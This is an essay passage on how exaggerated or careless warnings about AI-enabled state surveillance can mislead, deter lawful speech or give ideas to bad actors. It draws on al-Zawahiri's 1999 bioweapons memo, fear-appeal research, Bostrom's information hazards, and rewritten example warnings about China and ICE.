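### Al-Zawahiri's memo

A warning might also give someone an idea they would not otherwise have had. The best-known example concerns biological weapons. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later succeeded Osama bin Laden as leader of al-Qaeda, wrote to the group's military chief. He said al-Qaeda had noticed such weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" by often expressing concern about how easy they were to make. The next month the two men started a programme with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

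René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center, suggest that William Cohen, then US defence secretary, was one source of al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead dated that interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent.

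The memo is good evidence that Western warnings drew al-Zawahiri's attention, because he said so privately to a colleague. It does not identify Cohen's broadcast or show that al-Qaeda would otherwise have ignored these weapons. Bin Laden had already declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty.

The claim that such weapons were easy to make proved wrong for al-Qaeda. A Pakistani microbiologist failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His replacement had only a bachelor's degree, and the group abandoned its laboratory after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. Exaggerated warnings may have drawn al-Qaeda to a weapon it could not make, and an accurate warning that stressed the difficulty might have interested al-Zawahiri less.

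The analogy with surveillance only partly holds. Companies already pitch new surveillance tools to governments, so most critics tell governments little they don't know. A critic is more likely to give them an idea by describing an unusual use of a common tool, such as using an AI agent to identify an anonymous critic for a few dollars. There seems to be no documented case of a government adopting a surveillance tool because critics had warned about it.

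In another respect, exaggeration is more dangerous with surveillance than with biological weapons. A surveillance system can frighten people even if it doesn't work, whereas Al-Qaeda's failed laboratory could not infect anyone. A government that buys a faulty system because of exaggerated claims may therefore still get some of what it wanted.

### Bluffing offenders

Police and companies sometimes exaggerate monitoring to deter crime or misuse, as when a shop puts up a dummy camera. For *'Cycle Thieves, We Are Watching You'* (2012), Daniel Nettle and colleagues put signs with that message and a picture of staring eyes at three bicycle parking areas on a British university campus. Over the next year, thefts fell by 62% there but rose by 65% elsewhere on the campus, so the thieves seem to have moved to places without signs.

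They probably did not frighten cyclists, because people parking their own bicycles don't expect the police to mistake them for thieves. The line between innocent and punishable conduct is less clear for speech and reading. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a government exaggerates its monitoring of websites about explosives so much that everyone thinks punishment is ten times as likely as before.

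| Person | Value of reading | Expected loss before | Expected loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious student | 1 | 0.05% × 1,000 = 0.5, so reads | 0.5% × 1,000 = 5, so stops |
| Hesitant attacker | 100 | 1% × 5,000 = 50, so reads | 10% × 5,000 = 500, so stops |
| Determined attacker | 1,000 | 1% × 5,000 = 50, so reads | 10% × 5,000 = 500, so reads |

When a government exaggerates its surveillance, it deters the hesitant attacker but also the innocent student, while the most dangerous person carries on. The student would be deterred unless they were confident that the authorities could tell them from an attacker. An AI company faces the same problem if it exaggerates how closely it watches for misuse. Someone with an innocent question about poisons or abortion may not ask it, especially if they do not know what the company counts as misuse.

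A bluff can also lose its effect on offenders sooner than on lawful people. Suppose the police claim to catch 20% of offences but really catch 1%. An offender would have an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of getting away with ten offences if the claim were true, compared with 90% (0.99¹⁰) at the real rate. An offender who gets away with ten therefore has good reason to think the police are bluffing. A lawful person who stopped speaking out at the first warning gets no such evidence, and may remain silent long after offenders have stopped believing the claim.

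A bluff can also fail when ordinary people test it, as unveiled women did in Iran. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect fear to turn to anger once people discover the limits of the surveillance. That may happen, but a government that can no longer frighten people with cameras can still use force, as Iran's did in January 2026.

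## How researchers can report surveillance risk

Researchers can unintentionally exaggerate surveillance by leaving out a forecast's condition or trusting an unchecked citation. Even people who work on AI safety have published weakly supported claims. These include claims about what governments already do, claims about abilities that researchers have tested, and forecasts.

### An audit of published warnings

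In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei predicted that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. A government might then list everyone who disagreed with it, including people who had never said so. He warned of "a true panopticon on a scale that we don't see today". The government would actually be watching people, whereas Bentham's panopticon prison relied on prisoners believing they might be watched.

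This is a forecast, and Amodei words it as one, using "could" and "might" throughout. The passage cites no evidence. Its one footnote adds the argument that other countries could not defend themselves against the most powerful AI in the world. He thought AI more capable than any person might be only one or two years away.

Some parts of the forecast have more support than others. Language models can already read messages very cheaply and identify some pseudonymous writers. But nobody seems to have publicly tested whether software can detect political views that people have never expressed. Its mistakes would also be hard to discover, because the accused person would have said nothing that could prove the software wrong.

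Amodei separately states that China has already used AI surveillance against Uyghurs, a well-documented claim about present use. Others can blur the distinction between present use and his forecast when they quote him. The Innovator's *How AI Is Fueling The Age Of Mass Surveillance* quotes the forecast accurately, including its conditions. But the article opens with a camera that checks every face in a Shanghai square and says near the end that "the technology has arrived", so a reader could easily mistake the forecast for a description of the present.

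*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, a 2025 paper by Barez, Friend and colleagues, urges machine learning researchers to build tools that protect people from surveillance. It says that China's Sharp Eyes programme connects over 200 million AI-enabled cameras for "100% coverage", and cites Feldstein's *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019), but that article does not mention Sharp Eyes or contain either figure. The 200 million figure resembles counts of all surveillance cameras in China. Human Rights Watch, for example, cited 176 million for 2016, but that count included cameras in private spaces and did not show how many used AI. "100% coverage" sounds more like an official target than a measurement.

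The paper's abstract also lists "no human in the loop" as a feature shared by city-wide face recognition, online censorship and predictive policing. But the Human Rights Watch report on Xinjiang that Barez and colleagues cite describes officials visiting people, questioning them and filling in forms, and Chinese censors still need human reviewers. The introduction refers more cautiously to an "expanded capacity" for automated decisions, which is easier to defend. The paper repeats the early account that companies let the NSA into their servers under PRISM, and cites a *Washington Post* story that the newspaper soon revised.

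These errors do not undermine the case for protective tools. Elsewhere, Barez and colleagues are careful not to claim that machine learning caused the worldwide rise in authoritarian politics, and they list the weaknesses of the protections they propose.

An online wiki estimates that AI surveillance cuts dissent by 50 to 70%. Measuring this would require defining dissent and comparing similar places with and without AI surveillance. The closest evidence comes from Beraja and colleagues, who found that good weather raised unrest at most half as much where Chinese police had bought both face recognition and cameras. That overlaps with the wiki's range, but it covers only how unrest responds to weather in some Chinese prefectures. In Karpa's study in Kazakhstan, a reminder of surveillance had a far smaller effect. Unless someone has made a broader comparison, the wiki's figure is a guess, though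 the range makes it look like a measurement.

### What frightening messages achieve

Researchers may exaggerate surveillance risk because they think fear persuades people. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles on whether it does, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, by measuring how far their attitudes, intentions or behaviour moved in the direction the message recommended.

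Frightening messages worked, with an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The effect was 0.43 (about 67%) when the message also told people that they could take the recommended step or that it would help, and 0.21 (about 58%) when it did not. The two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways, so this added information may not explain the whole gap.

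In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest gain or loss, but it gives little reason to expect that exaggeration will persuade more people.

About four in five of the samples concerned health, which makes the results hard to apply to surveillance. A warning about surveillance does harm if it leads people to give up lawful speech, whereas giving up cigarettes is what an anti-smoking campaign intends. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there were no identifiable circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. But the analysis counted a backfire only when people moved away from the message's recommendation. A warning that persuaded readers to install an encrypted app but also frightened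 them out of joining a protest would count as a success.

*Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns*, from the University of Waterloo, describes a smaller 2013 review that gives more reason for caution. Across its six studies, threats had an effect only when people felt able to act. Both reviews support telling readers what they can do.

### When accurate reports cause harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information. An accurate report about surveillance can pose such a hazard, but an exaggerated warning does not meet the definition because Bostrom deliberately excluded false information.

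Bostrom distinguishes information hazards by what the information contains. Working code for identifying anonymous critics would be a data hazard, because a police force could use it immediately. The general observation that an AI agent can identify them for a few dollars would be an idea hazard. Even if police already knew about the method, an article that identified it as the most effective could create an attention hazard, because they would no longer have to compare methods themselves. Bostrom himself gives the example of a government database that works as intended. A later government may misuse it, or a foreign one may copy it.

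His "norm hazard" applies to reports about chilling effects. Some behaviour depends on what people expect others to do, and true information can change those expectations for the worse. After reading about monitoring, Xu's students expected far fewer others to complain. News that most people have gone quiet may therefore silence others. Researchers who report how many people stopped speaking should also report how many carried on.

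Bostrom notes that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge, that secrecy leads to corruption, and that more information may fix the problems caused by partial information. He does not conclude that people should generally hide dangerous facts. Withholding a general description of surveillance mostly hurts the public, since governments usually know it already. But publishing a working tool or a list of identifiable dissidents gives the police something they can use, and readers can understand the danger without it.

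Describing what a surveillance system misses can help both the people it watches and the police. For example, people may learn to leave their phones at home, but police may also learn to look for anyone who does. Researchers should consider which group will probably act on the information first, especially if only a few people use that method to avoid surveillance.

### What a careful report includes

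A reader deciding whether to speak has to estimate p in the decision rule. Since p depends on how well the authorities perform each of the four steps of monitoring, researchers should specify which step they are describing. "AI monitors every citizen" could mean that cameras record everyone, that software can identify everyone, or that police act on what the software finds, and the risk to the reader is very different in each case.

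Researchers should also date their claims. For example, Human Rights Watch's evidence on the Xinjiang app dates from 2017 and may understate what police can do now. Old evidence can also overstate a danger, as when writers describe scoring pilots that Chinese cities have abandoned as if they were still running.

The strength of the evidence matters as much as its date. Court records and observed use are usually the best evidence of what a system does in practice, while an independent test shows what it can do under test conditions. A contract shows what the police wanted, and a sales pitch shows what a company wants them to believe. Researchers need to assess each claim separately, because a city can have cameras without having software that can recognise dissent. They also need to distinguish use from abuse. In a global index published in 2019, Feldstein found AI surveillance in 51% of advanced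 democracies but noted that this did not necessarily mean they were abusing it.

Organisers want to know how often a system misses people like them, and bystanders want to know how often it flags harmless people, so researchers should report both error rates. They should also report how many people were searched, since even a tiny error rate can produce many false flags when many people are searched. If the error rates are secret, researchers should say so. Feldstein did this for Xinjiang, writing that the thresholds for flagging people were unclear and that the software was probably producing many false matches.

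Researchers should say who is at risk, because an average can mislead nearly everyone. Suppose a minority makes up 1% of a government's critics, and police punish 10% of the critics in that minority but only 0.01% of the rest. The average risk is then about 0.11%, which is 11 times the risk to most critics and about one-ninetieth of the risk to those in the minority.

They should also attribute each boast to whoever made it and explain what it leaves out. Feldstein reports the Chinese company Yitu's claim that its system can identify a person in a database of 1.8 billion photographs in three seconds. The claim gives the system's speed but not how often it picks the right person. The awards that Yitu's software had won from two US government bodies are better evidence of its accuracy.

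Finally, a report should explain what protection exists and where it fails. Feldstein found that many civil society groups in repressive countries were not using widely available tools such as encryption. Encryption does not protect a message from an informer in the group or an officer holding an unlocked phone. Advice on protection must also suit local conditions. In Xinjiang, officials had to record whether people used WhatsApp, so installing an encrypted app could attract attention.

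### A warning and a reassurance, rewritten

The Innovator states that AI can pick a person out from millions of faces, follow them across a city and predict their behaviour, "all without a single human analyst in the loop". A more careful warning about China could read:

> Chinese police can check whether a face matches an identity card. In 2018 a city police department ordered software to cover at least 30 million faces, but the public record does not show how often the software picks the wrong person. In Xinjiang in 2017, software used mostly simple rules to flag people, and officials then questioned them. Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims faced by far the greatest danger. After the 2022 protests, some participants in Beijing said police had traced their phones. Leaving a phone at home prevents this kind of tracing, but in Xinjiang giving up a smartphone could make police suspicious.

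This version drops the claim about predicting behaviour, because the evidence from China does not show that police can predict it reliably. It is less dramatic, but readers learn that surveillance of their phones may be a bigger risk to them than facial recognition.

A reassurance can go wrong in the same ways. In March 2026, after ICE had denied having a database of protesters and had found no entries for two observers in Maine, someone might have written: "ICE keeps no records on people who film its agents, so observers have nothing to fear." By December, a careful version would have been:

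ICE denies having a database of protesters. In April 2026 its acting director acknowledged that it keeps official records on some people its agents did not arrest. In October, people suing the government said that agents in Maine had created records on several observers, and on a woman whose spouse had watched agents from her car. The total number of such records is unknown. Filming agents in Maine is legal if it does not interfere with their work. Observers who arrive on foot give agents no number plate to check, but agents may still photograph their faces.

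The original version wrongly applied a denial about one kind of database to all records. The new version still includes the fact that filming is legal, which observers may need to know as much as the warning.

### Attention and the danger of reassurance

Critics may object that careful wording loses attention, and they are partly right. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote his essay to jar people and provoke public debate, and a list of qualifications seldom does that. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) thought the remedies were a better reason to read the essay than the warnings, though the warnings had dominated the headlines. The experiments on fear do not show whether careful wording loses readers, because participants saw the messages whether or not they would have chosen to read them.

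But accurate reports can be striking too. The story of Carly Williams's border stop is interesting even without an all-seeing AI. Amodei's essay also attracted wide coverage despite its conditional wording and 20,000-word length, although it helped that he runs a leading AI company.

Exaggeration also gives officials something they can truthfully deny, such as the existence of a separate database of protesters. If a critic instead asks whether ICE has any record of a person who was filming lawfully, it is harder for officials to evade the question with a narrow answer.

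The more serious objection is that if a researcher wrongly says a system is weak, someone may speak out and go to prison. It is still better to publish the range that the evidence supports than to exaggerate to be safe, because exaggeration silences people who could have spoken at little risk. Suppose the evidence puts p between 0.2% and 5%, and speaking is worth 10 to each of three people who would suffer different harm if punished.

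| Harm from punishment (C) | Speaks if p is below | If p is 0.2% | If p is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | Speaks | Speaks |
| 1,000 | 1% | Speaks | Stays silent |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | Stays silent | Stays silent |

The first and third people can decide despite the uncertain evidence, but the second needs to know more. A report that gave only the high or low end of the range could mislead that person. With the whole range, they can look for better information, find a safer way to speak, or wait.

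Researchers trying to avoid spreading fear can understate a danger, which can also harm people. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2019) cites a US State Department estimate that Chinese authorities had arbitrarily detained between 1 and 2 million people with the help of surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet. The estimate is uncertain, and it does not show how many of those people the software selected. But the leaked bulletin from June 2017 shows that officials sent most of the people whom the Xinjiang platform had flagged in one week to the camps. A researcher who reported that month only that the software used crude rules would have described the software correctly, but a Uyghur who felt reassured by the report and kept using WhatsApp could have been detained the next week.
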